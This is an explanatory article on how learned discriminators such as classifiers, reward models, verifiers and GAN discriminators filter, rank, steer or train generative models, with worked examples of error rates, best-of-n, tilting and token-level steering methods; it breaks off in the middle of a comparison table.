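# Selecting and steering generated outputs with a learned discriminator, and how it fails

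## What is a learned discriminator, and how is it used on a generator's outputs?

A learned discriminator is a trained model that scores, accepts or rejects the outputs of another model, the generator, which may produce text, images, code or mathematical proofs. People build discriminators because recognising a good output is often easier than producing one, and because a model can check far more outputs than human readers have time to check. A discriminator only approximates the judgement its builders wanted, so it makes errors and lets some bad outputs through.

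*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes two models that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The first is a generator that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The second estimates whether a character gets hurt in each proposed sentence, since the aim is to produce stories in which nobody does.

### Kinds of discriminator

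Discriminators differ mostly in their training data. The injury checker is a classifier trained on sentences that people labelled injurious or harmless. It outputs the probability that a new sentence is injurious, and a threshold turns that probability into a decision.

Now suppose the owners also want the stories to be good. Few people can say whether a sentence deserves 6.1 or 6.8 out of ten, but most can say which of two sentences they prefer. A reward model learns a numerical score from such comparisons. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that a person prefers sentence A to sentence B depends only on the gap between their scores:

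$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons can only determine the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

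A verifier checks whether an output is correct. Unlike stories, arithmetic problems have an answer key. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled many solutions to each school mathematics problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. A verifier can also be an ordinary program, such as a unit test that runs code and compares the result with the expected one. Such a program is not a learned discriminator, though it too can be wrong.

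*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) distinguishes reward models, which return any real number, from verifiers, which return 0 or 1. Other work uses "verifier" more loosely. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier returns a probability, and *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) also counts "generative" verifiers, which write out a critique or judgement.

A judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate something, and it needs no training for the task. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied judges as a cheap substitute for human raters and described three forms: the judge picks the better of two answers, grades a single answer, or grades an answer given a reference solution. They expected judges to work partly because such models had often already been trained on human feedback.

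The word "discriminator" comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN's discriminator learns to distinguish samples from a real dataset, labeled 1, from the generator's samples, labeled 0. It learns to identify a sample's origin, not its quality or correctness. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

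In the story example, the real samples would be sentences by human authors. If a type of sentence is three times as common in the human writing as in the generator's output, and the discriminator is given equal numbers of sentences from both, its best possible output for that type is 3/(3+1), or 0.75. Once the generator matches the human authors exactly, the best possible output is 1/2 for every sentence. A high score from a GAN discriminator therefore means that a sentence is more typical of the human authors than of this generator. A dull sentence can score high for that reason, and the scores shift as the generator changes.

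### Four uses, from shallow to deep

Filtering leaves the generator unchanged and discards the outputs that the discriminator rejects. If a sentence from the story writer has an injury score above the threshold, the system drops it and generates another. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a strict filter for olympiad mathematics, which accepts a proof only if all sixteen verifier judgements pass it. Statisticians call the basic procedure rejection sampling, and they used it decades before it was applied to language models.

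Ranking compares outputs with one another. In its simplest form, best-of-n, the system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike a filter, which can reject every output, ranking always returns something, even when all n outputs are bad.

Some early examples come from story generation. *Plan, Write, and Revise* (2019) presents a story writer with two trained discriminators, one for creativity and one for relevance. The system adds their weighted scores to the log-probability that the generator assigns to a sentence. A sentence whose log-probability is 1.0 lower than another's will therefore still rank above it if its weighted score is 1.4 higher. In *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020) sampled several continuations and ranked them, in a system that takes turns with a human storyteller. Cobbe and colleagues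 cite that work as a precedent for their method, which samples 100 solutions and returns the one with the highest verifier score.

Steering changes an output while it is still being generated. *GeDi* (2020), an early example for text, guides one language model with others trained to write text of a given class, such as positive or negative in tone. It uses the contrast between the classes to influence which words the first model chooses.

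*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) describes a more recent design for a generator that starts from masked positions and fills them in block by block. After each block, a verifier scores the whole text, including the positions that are still masked. If the score is below a threshold, the generator produces four alternative versions of that block, and the one with the best score replaces the original. Steering is difficult because the discriminator has to score fragments such as "She raised the knife and", which could continue with someone being wounded or with someone slicing a loaf.

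Training changes the generator itself by updating its parameters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is an influential example that built on a long line of earlier work with human ratings. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing a game or controlling a simulated robot. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts behaviour by trial and reward, changed the agent to raise the predicted reward. The comparisons, the reward model's learning and the agent's training all ran at the same time.

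GANs also train the generator against a discriminator. With images, the generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would alter the score. Words are discrete and can't be changed slightly in this way, so according to *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), GANs for language have to treat the discriminator's score as a reward and use reinforcement learning. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator of this type with a verifier, and counts the discriminator's score only for outputs that pass the verifier.

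Steering and training can use the same gradient. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) explains that steering applies it to the sample, while training applies it to the generator's parameters. Steering therefore leaves the generator unchanged, but after training, the discriminator's influence, including its mistakes, remains in the generator even when the discriminator is switched off.

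### Two ways to be wrong

A discriminator makes a wrong acceptance when it accepts a bad output, and a wrong rejection when it rejects a good one. The wrong acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and the wrong rejection rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. These rates alone aren't enough to work out how many bad outputs readers will see, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of the generator's outputs that are bad before any check.

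Suppose the story writer produces 1,000 sentences and 30 of them are injurious, a base rate of 3%. The discriminator accepts 10% of the injurious sentences and rejects 20% of the harmless ones. It lets through 3 injurious sentences and 776 harmless ones, so about 0.4% of the accepted sentences are injurious. If a different generator has a base rate of 30%, the same discriminator with the same error rates lets through 30 injurious sentences and 560 harmless ones, so about 5% of the accepted sentences are injurious.

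The literature mostly uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", which cause confusion because "positive" means whatever the discriminator is meant to detect. A positive is a hazard in hazard detection but usually a correct answer in answer checking.

| | Discriminator accepts | Discriminator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is bad** | Wrong acceptance. Hazard detection: false negative. Answer checking: false positive. | Right rejection. Hazard detection: true positive. Answer checking: true negative. |
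| **Output is good** | Right acceptance. Hazard detection: true negative. Answer checking: true positive. | Wrong rejection. Hazard detection: false positive. Answer checking: false negative. |

Ziegler and colleagues use "false negatives" to mean injurious sentences that the classifier failed to flag. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the term for correct answers that a verifier rejected, as do Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors.

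A paper's field doesn't reliably indicate what "false positive" and "false negative" mean in it. The verifier in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) checks arguments in economic theory by looking for errors, so a false positive is a spurious objection and a false negative is a missed error. "Wrong acceptance" and "wrong rejection" keep their meanings whatever the verifier looks for.

Both terms assume there is a fact about whether an output is good. True quality is what the designers want, and the proxy score is what the discriminator measures. Someone has to decide what true quality is. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer that rests on flawed steps. It is a good output if the designers want right answers, but a wrong acceptance if they want valid reasoning.

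*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* describes the relationship between proxy and truth precisely, as the probability that an output with a given score r is correct. With a helpful proxy, this probability rises with r. However, the definition doesn't guarantee that it keeps rising at the highest scores, which are the ones ranking selects.

### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

All four uses change the mix of outputs, and the size of the change matters, since a discriminator is most reliable on outputs like the ones it learned from. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q it is

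$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, taken over outputs drawn from the new distribution. It is zero if the distribution hasn't changed and positive otherwise.

Suppose the story writer ends happily 10% of the time, and selection by a discriminator that scores happy endings higher raises this to 50%. Happy endings are now 5 times as likely, and other endings 0.56 times as likely. The divergence is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56, which is 0.80 − 0.29, or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Goodfellow stresses that the order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them here gives 0.37.

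Training often uses the KL divergence to limit how far the generator changes. Liu and colleagues define the objective as the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the generator before this stage of training. With τ = 0.1, the move to 50% happy endings incurs a penalty of 0.051, so it improves the objective only if the average score rises by more than that. The objective is highest for a tilted distribution, which multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of its score and then rescales the results.

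### Where error enters

Labels can introduce errors. Cobbe and colleagues had to accept that some solutions labelled "correct" reach the right number through bad reasoning. When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers a comparison at random, however obvious the choice. Some labelling problems have no right answer. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in values as well as in care, and a single score fitted to all of them may misrepresent many of them. Researchers at Redwood deliberately made their classifier more cautious by counting every sentence that labellers marked "Unsure" as injurious.

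Even with perfect labels, a discriminator only approximates the property it is trained to detect, because it has to generalise from a finite number of examples. It may overfit, memorising accidents of its training examples, or underfit, missing real patterns. If most of the injurious sentences in the training set mention blood, the discriminator may rely on that word and wrongly pass "The rope gave way high above the rocks."

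That would be a systematic error, meaning one tied to a feature of the output. In the distinction Gupta and Joshi adopt, a random error is unrelated to any such feature once we know whether the output is good or bad. The difference matters most in training, because a generator can learn to avoid the word "blood" but cannot learn to bring about a random error. An error is exploitable if the discriminator systematically accepts a kind of bad output that the generator can learn to produce.

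The last source of error is selection itself. Picking the highest-scoring output favors outputs that the discriminator overrates, so a discriminator that is accurate on average can still be wrong about nearly everything it picks. Suppose ten candidate sentences all deserve a 5, and the discriminator's scores are off by up to a point in either direction. The errors roughly cancel over the ten, but the top-ranked sentence is the most overrated one, and its score is probably close to 6.

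Training can go further than ranking because it can move the generator towards outputs that were rare or absent in the discriminator's training data. Liu and colleagues warn that accurate predictions on the old outputs don't guarantee accurate predictions on the new ones. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons while the agent trained, so that the reward model would also learn from the agent's latest behaviour, but many discriminators are not updated this way. Published error rates don't settle how accurate a verifier will be during training, because the outputs it judges keep changing, and almost all of the rates that Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of outputs.

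## What distribution of outputs does filtering or ranking produce?

Filtering and ranking change how often each output appears, but they can't add outputs that the generator couldn't already produce. They multiply each output's original probability by a factor that depends on the discriminator, then rescale the results to sum to one. Filters, best-of-n and tilting differ only in that factor.

### The filtered distribution

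Let p(y) be the probability that the generator produces output y, and a(y) the probability that the discriminator accepts it. On any single draw, the generator produces y and the discriminator accepts it with probability p(y)a(y). Dividing by the chance that a draw yields any accepted output gives the distribution that readers see:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,a(y)$$

Z is the acceptance rate, so the system needs 1/Z draws on average for each output it keeps. The resulting distribution depends only on how likely outputs are to be accepted relative to each other. A discriminator that accepted everything with probability 1/2 would double the number of draws and leave the distribution unchanged. Since a(y) can't exceed 1, no output can become more than 1/Z times as likely as before. In *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, Verine, Pydi and colleagues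 (2024) also prove the converse, that a filter with an acceptance rate of at least 1/K can produce any distribution in which no output becomes more than K times as likely.

The share of bad outputs follows directly. Let b be the base rate of bad outputs, f the wrong acceptance rate and g the wrong rejection rate. A draw is bad and accepted with probability bf, and good and accepted with probability (1 − b)(1 − g), so

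$$\text{bad share among accepted outputs} = \frac{bf}{bf + (1-b)(1-g)}$$

If 20% of outputs are bad (b = 0.2), and the discriminator accepts 10% of bad outputs (f = 0.1) and rejects 30% of good ones (g = 0.3), then it accepts 58% of all outputs (0.02 + 0.56), and 3.4% of those are bad. Drawing again after each rejection leaves the 3.4% unchanged, because the error rates are the same for every draw.

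The filter multiplies the ratio of bad to good outputs by f/(1 − g), where f is the wrong acceptance rate and g is the wrong rejection rate. Here that factor is 1/7, so the ratio falls from 1:4 to 1:28, and 3.4% of the accepted outputs are bad. Halving f would cut that share to 1.8%, while halving g would cut it only to 2.9%.

Wrong rejections do more damage to the mix of good outputs. Suppose 70% of the story writer's sentences are harmless and don't mention blood, 10% are harmless and do ("The nurse drew blood for the test"), and 20% are injurious. The discriminator wrongly rejects one in five of the harmless sentences that don't mention blood and all of those that do. Its overall wrong rejection rate is then 30%, as before, and the bad share is still 3.4%. But the filtered stories no longer contain any harmless mentions of blood, and someone who knew only b, f and g could not tell.

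### Filtering back to the real data

A filter can accept each output with some probability instead of rejecting everything below a threshold. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) uses a GAN's discriminator to set these probabilities so that the accepted images should follow the distribution of the real data.

The method rearranges the formula for an ideal GAN discriminator's output, D(y) = p_data(y) / (p_data(y) + p(y)), where p_data is the distribution of the real data:

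$$\frac{D(y)}{1 - D(y)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p(y)}$$

Let M be the largest value of the ratio p_data(y)/p(y). If the filter accepts y with probability equal to this ratio divided by M, the factor p(y) in the filtering formula cancels, so the accepted outputs follow p_data. The acceptance rate is 1/M.

Suppose a generator writes 60% dialogue, 30% description and 10% jokes, and human authors write 30%, 40% and 30%. The ratios of the human share to the generator's share are 0.5, 1.33 and 3, so M is 3, and the filter accepts a sixth of the dialogue, four ninths of the description and all the jokes. It keeps a third of all sentences, in the human proportions of 30%, 40% and 30%. A filter that rejected every sentence with a ratio below 1 would remove all the dialogue, even though dialogue makes up 30% of what human authors write.

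Azadi and colleagues tested this difference on a toy problem where the real data formed 25 clusters on a grid. They compared random acceptance with a hard threshold set to accept the same fraction of samples. Random acceptance, with extra training to bring the discriminator closer to the ideal, raised the share of samples close to a real cluster from 70% to 90% and lost no clusters. The threshold lost 5 clusters. Without the extra training, the threshold produced the highest share of good samples of any scheme they tried, but those samples came from only 4 clusters.

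Exact recovery needs conditions that real GANs don't meet, as Azadi and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can train the ideal discriminator, and on a finite dataset it would be undesirable because it would reject everything except the training examples. The generator must also be able to produce everything in the real data, because an acceptance rule can't add outputs that the generator never produces. M is also unknown and can be very large. They estimated it from 10,000 samples, and in one set of 20,000 generated samples, 98.9% had an acceptance probability below one in ten thousand. To accept enough images to be useful, they added a constant, γ, that raises acceptance probabilities. With it, the method improved a strong image generator's Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate classifier finds recognisable and varied, from 62 to 76.

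Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018) point out in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* that, with the γ adjustment, even a perfect discriminator no longer recovers the real data distribution. In their one-dimensional example, the adjusted filter completely missed a cluster that the generator rarely produced.

Their alternative does not need M. It keeps a current sample and draws a new one from the generator. If the new sample has a higher ratio, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the new sample replaces the current one with probability equal to the new ratio divided by the old. A joke (ratio 3) always replaces a description (1.33), while dialogue (0.5) replaces a description 37.5% of the time. The procedure repeats this step, often 640 times, and outputs the final sample. Each output therefore takes a fixed amount of computation, but a finite number of steps only approximates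 the real distribution.

Because the rule uses ratios, it can give wrong results when the discriminator's probabilities are wrong, even if the discriminator ranks images perfectly. Turner and colleagues therefore calibrated the discriminator on held-out samples, adjusting its outputs to match the observed frequencies of real images. For one generator of small photographs, the Inception Score was 2.88 without selection, 3.11 with their method and 3.38 with their method and calibration. Azadi and colleagues' filter reached 2.98, or 3.07 with calibration.

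Verine and colleagues instead ask what the best filter is when the user can make only K draws per accepted output. They multiply all the acceptance probabilities by a constant, cap them at 1, and choose the constant so that the filter accepts 1/K of the samples. With K = 2, the outputs in the story example are 34% dialogue, 46% description and 20% jokes. Jokes reach only 20% because two draws per output can at most double their share. The researchers prove that no filter with the same acceptance rate brings the outputs closer to the real data, by any measure in a broad family that includes KL divergence. On the 25 clusters, with each method accepting about 40% of samples, this rule raised the share of good samples from 56% to 93%, while both earlier methods raised it to 90%.

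All of these rules still depend on accurate ratios. Ding, Wang and Welch (2019), in *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that D/(1 − D) is the right ratio only for the original GAN training objective, and they train a separate network to estimate it for other kinds of GAN. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2021), in *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs*, raise the harder problem that realistic and generated images each occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and the two regions may hardly overlap. The true ratio would then be zero for almost every generated image. Filtering did improve the samples in Azadi's and Turner's measurements, but those gains aren't evidence that it recovered the real distribution.

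### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has no threshold, so whether an output survives depends on its competitors. Let F(y) be the share of the generator's outputs that score below y. For y to win, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so if no two outputs have the same score, the density of the selected output is

$$q_n(y) = n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}\,p(y)$$

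Picking the highest-scoring of n = 100 draws makes an output at the very top of the score distribution 100 times as likely as in a single draw, and one at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely. A median output almost never appears. The pick lies in the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, because it misses only if all 100 draws do. Half of all picks come from the top 0.7%.

These are percentiles of the proxy score. Depending on the discriminator, the top 1% by score may not be the top 1% by true quality, and true quality can fall when n is large enough.

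The formula depends only on ranks, so rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change the output distribution. It also implies that the best of n draws scores higher than one fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to have the highest score. This probability is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 100, though ties reduce it.

To find the KL divergence, replace each output by its percentile u, which runs from 0 to 1. Before selection u is uniform, and afterwards it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected outputs. The average of ln u among them is −1/n, so

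$$D_{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Strong selection by this method requires many samples, since each additional 2.3 nats takes about ten times as many.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, for a generator with finitely many possible outputs, the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, and sometimes a very loose one. Many papers have treated it as exact. The simplest example in the paper has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the better output's probability approaches 1, twice its original value, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100.

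The formula fails here because the same output keeps coming up, and drawing it again doesn't move the distribution any further. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Long answers usually have tiny probabilities, which is why *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) treats the formula as nearly exact for language models. But for prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already too high at around 20 samples. It is still safe to use for limiting divergence, since the true divergence is never larger than the formula gives.

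### Tilting

Best-of-n fixes the number of draws and accepts whatever drift results. Training with a KL penalty sets a price on drift instead, and a short calculation shows why the tilted distribution maximises its objective. Write the tilted distribution as

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

where r(y) is the score and τ the weight of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ ln(p*(y)/p(y)) + τ ln C. Substituting this for the score turns the objective for any candidate distribution q into

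$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \tau D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tau \ln C - \tau D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

The term τ ln C doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals p*.

The story writer ends 10% of its stories happily. If happy endings score 0.22 higher than others and τ is 0.1, tilting multiplies their odds by e^2.2, or about 9, which raises their share to 50%. Halving τ would multiply the original odds by about 81 and raise the share to 90%.

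Best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the outputs, while tilting also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose 10% of generated endings are happy, and each scores 0.01 above every ending that isn't happy. Tilting with τ = 0.1 raises the share of happy endings to 10.9%. Best-of-20 returns a happy ending whenever at least one of the 20 is happy, which happens 88% of the time.

Tilting is more dangerous than best-of-n when the discriminator badly overrates an output. Suppose it scores one output in a million 20τ above all the rest. Tilting multiplies that output's odds by e^20, about 485 million, which gives it about 99.8% of the probability. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, so best-of-100 returns this one about once in 10,000 attempts.

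*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for scores without ties, the two methods produce the same distribution exactly when e^(r/τ) is proportional to F^(n−1). The score must then equal a constant plus τ(n − 1) times the logarithm of the output's percentile. Such scores have a maximum and an exponential tail below it, and there is no general reason for a reward model's scores to have that shape. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that the divergence per token (roughly, per word) between the two methods approaches zero as outputs get longer, if the score is a sum of local contributions and n grows exponentially with length. That growth limits the practical use of the result, because a drift of 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens corresponds to e^10, or about 22,000, samples for every answer.

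Different distributions may be about equally efficient. Beirami and colleagues consider a generator whose three possible outputs have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, from worst to best. The table shows the results of three methods on this generator. For tilting, an output's score is its chance of beating a new sample from the generator, counting a tie as half a win, and τ is set so that tilting has the same divergence as best-of-3.

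| | Worst | Middle | Best | KL divergence | Win rate against a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0 | 50% |
| Best-of-3 | 3% | 70% | 27% | 0.32 | 68% |
| Tilting | 6% | 60% | 34% | 0.32 | 69% |
| Filter that rejects the worst | 0% | 86% | 14% | 0.36 | 65% |

The filter drifts further and wins less often because it treats the middle and best outputs alike, but it needs only 1.4 draws per output instead of three. Beirami and colleagues conclude more generally that best-of-n gives more improvement per unit of drift, while drawing until an output reaches a threshold gives more per unit of computation.

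Two variants of best-of-n come closer to tilting without any training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes picking one of the n candidates at random, each with probability proportional to an exponential of its score. The KL divergence from the tilted distribution then falls in proportion to 1/n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution, which is almost as efficient as tilting.

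### Loss of diversity

All of these methods concentrate probability on fewer outputs unless they target a distribution that is itself varied, as Azadi and colleagues' filter does. Tilting is gentler than best-of-n only when τ is large enough to keep small preferences small. With τ = 0.05, a half-point gap in score between two equally common answers becomes odds of 22,000 to 1. Answers with equal scores keep their original ratio, so a correct solution that the generator rarely finds stays rare relative to the usual one.

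*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of diversity. Best-of-n necessarily reduces variety among answers to one prompt, since it keeps only one of n candidates, but variety across answers to different prompts need not fall. With best-of-2 selection on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.100 to 0.103 in one setup and from 0.103 to 0.106 in another. This is weak evidence that variety across prompts survives selection, because best-of-2 shifts the output distribution by at most 0.19 nats, and a set of answers can use many different words while making the same few points.

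*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety both within and across prompts, and that raising the sampling temperature, which makes a generator's word choices more random, can't restore what training removed. Best-of-n also reduces variety in the outputs, but it leaves the generator unchanged, so turning off the selection restores the lost variety.

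### One prompt at a time, or all together

Most generators answer prompts, and the acceptance rate usually varies by prompt. The output distribution therefore depends on whether the system filters each prompt's answers separately or pools all the answers before filtering.

If the system samples answers to each prompt until the discriminator accepts one, every prompt ends up with one answer and the mix of prompts stays the same. If it instead filters a pool of answers to many prompts, each prompt's share of the accepted answers is proportional to its original share times its acceptance rate, so hard prompts make up less of the mix.

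Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 10% bad answers, and half are hard, with 90% bad answers. On both, the discriminator accepts a fraction f = 0.1 of bad answers and rejects a fraction g = 0.3 of good ones. It accepts 64% of the answers to easy prompts, and 1.6% of those accepted answers are bad. It accepts 16% of the answers to hard prompts, and 56% of those accepted answers are bad.

| | Share from hard prompts | Bad share overall |
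|---|---|---|
| Filter each prompt until one answer passes | 50% | 29% |
| Filter one pool of answers | 20% | 12.5% |

The pooled set looks much cleaner because the filter has removed most of the prompts that are hard for the generator, not because the discriminator is any better. A training set assembled this way has fewer errors but also fewer examples of those hard prompts.

Ranking answers to different prompts in one pool is also unreliable when the scores come from a reward model. The model learns from people's comparisons of answers to the same prompt, as Liu and colleagues describe, so it could add ten points to every answer to one prompt and fit the comparisons equally well. Best-of-n within each prompt would still pick the same answers, but a ranking of the whole pool would put that prompt's answers at the top, including the bad ones.

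## How does a discriminator steer an output while it is being generated?

Filtering is inefficient when the wanted property is rare. If one story in 10,000 rhymes, each rhyming story takes about 10,000 attempts. Steering applies the discriminator to each choice the generator makes as it generates, so a single attempt has a good chance of having the property.

### Bayes' rule for the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To steer towards an attribute a, the system multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next, then rescales:

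$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \;\propto\; P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; P(a \mid x_{\le i})$$

The generator supplies the first factor, P(x_i | x_{<i}), and the discriminator estimates the second, P(a | x_{≤i}). If the estimates are perfect, rescaling divides each step by P(a | x_{<i}), which is the discriminator's factor from the previous step. Multiplying the steps together cancels the intermediate discriminator factors and leaves P(x)P(a | x)/P(a). Perfect steering therefore produces the same distribution as a filter with an acceptance rate of P(a), but without rejecting any outputs.

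Suppose a story can open with token A or token B, and the generator gives them equal probability. It reaches a good ending 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Exact steering multiplies each token's probability by its chance of leading to a good ending. The resulting weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B, so it picks A 90% of the time. Real discriminators fall short of exact steering mostly at the early steps.

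Now suppose the discriminator recognises a good ending but gives both openings the same score. A stays at 50%. At the second step the discriminator rules out the bad endings, so every story that opened with B gets a good ending, which the generator would have chosen only one time in ten. All the stories end well, so checking only the endings would reveal no problem. But half of the stories open with B, compared with a tenth under exact steering, and the KL divergence from the unsteered generator is 1.20 nats instead of 0.69.

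Many systems also raise the discriminator's factor to a power, called the strength parameter. A strength of 0 turns steering off, 1 gives Bayes' rule, and larger values steer more strongly. In the example, a strength of 2 with perfect estimates raises A's share to 98.8%. Applying the same strength to complete stories would have left it at 90%, because a finished story scores 1 if it ends well and 0 if it doesn't, and squaring changes neither score. Applying strength token by token penalises openings whose endings are uncertain, even when the story would have turned out fine.

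### Four early designs

Four influential designs appeared between 2019 and 2021, and their main experiments used GPT-2-era models. They differ mainly in how they use the discriminator to change the next token.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto et al., 2019) introduced PPLM, which steers a generator by changing its hidden states, the stored activations that represent the text so far. A small attribute model estimates how strongly the text shows the desired attribute, and the gradient of that estimate gives the direction to shift the hidden states to raise it. PPLM makes three to ten such shifts, recomputes the next-token probabilities, draws a token and repeats this for the next token. The attribute model can be a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters. A KL penalty and a blend with the original probabilities keep the text close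 to what the generator would normally write.

Human raters judged 11% of the unsteered outputs and 47% of the steered ones to be on topic. Choosing the top-ranked of several unsteered outputs raised the share to only 16%. For sentiment, ranking alone raised accuracy from 19% to 42%, slightly more than steering alone (40%), and the two together reached 74%. Dathathri and colleagues argue that ranking works for sentiment because the generator writes, for example, negative sentences often enough for ranking to find one. Steering helps more when the generator rarely produces the desired attribute by itself.

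Scoring every candidate token with an ordinary classifier would be even slower than PPLM, because the classifier would have to read the text once for each of 20,000 or more candidates. *GeDi* avoids this by running its guiding language model twice per step, once with the wanted class label and once with the opposite one, and then using Bayes' rule to get a class probability for every candidate. If the model gives "delightful" a probability of 2% under the wanted label and 0.5% under the opposite one, and the text so far is neutral, then the text with that word added has an 80% chance of belonging to the wanted class. A word like "cinematic" is common in both good and bad film reviews, so it barely changes the class probability, which lets a model trained on film reviews steer other kinds of text. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116 for PPLM and 0.060 for the unsteered generator.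 It uses a steering strength above 1 and deletes some low-scoring tokens, so it doesn't sample from the exact conditional distribution.

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained the discriminator on every prefix of each training text and gave each prefix the finished text's label, so it learned to predict the outcome from unfinished text. Their hardest test was to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with the right metre, a rhyme and the end of a sentence. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of the couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned generator and none for PPLM or the unsteered model. In one couplet, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables FUDGE wrote "pretty", which let "clear" fall on the tenth. The classifiers had learned from ten million samples of the generator's own writing, so they predicted how this particular generator would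 continue. Yang and Klein left the strength at 1 because any other value departs from Bayes' rule.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the classifier with two language models, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text:

$$\tilde P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;\propto\; P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \left(\frac{P^+(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{P^-(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

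If the expert gives a token 3%, the anti-expert gives it 6% and α is 2, the token's weight falls to a quarter. Only tokens with high probability under the original generator are eligible, so a high ratio of expert to anti-expert probability can't lead to an absurd word.

The ratio measures how much a token changes the odds of the attribute, while Bayes' rule uses the change in its probability, which is by a smaller factor. In the two-token example, ideal experts would give a ratio of 9 for A and 1/9 for B. Even with α = 1, A's share would be 98.8% instead of the 90% given by Bayes' rule. Liu, Sap and colleagues used α = 2.0 to reduce toxicity and α = 3.2 to control sentiment.

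They also compared DExperts with PPLM and GeDi on harmless prompts that can lead to toxic text, sampling 25 continuations of each prompt. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| | Chance of a toxic continuation among 25 | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs, relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
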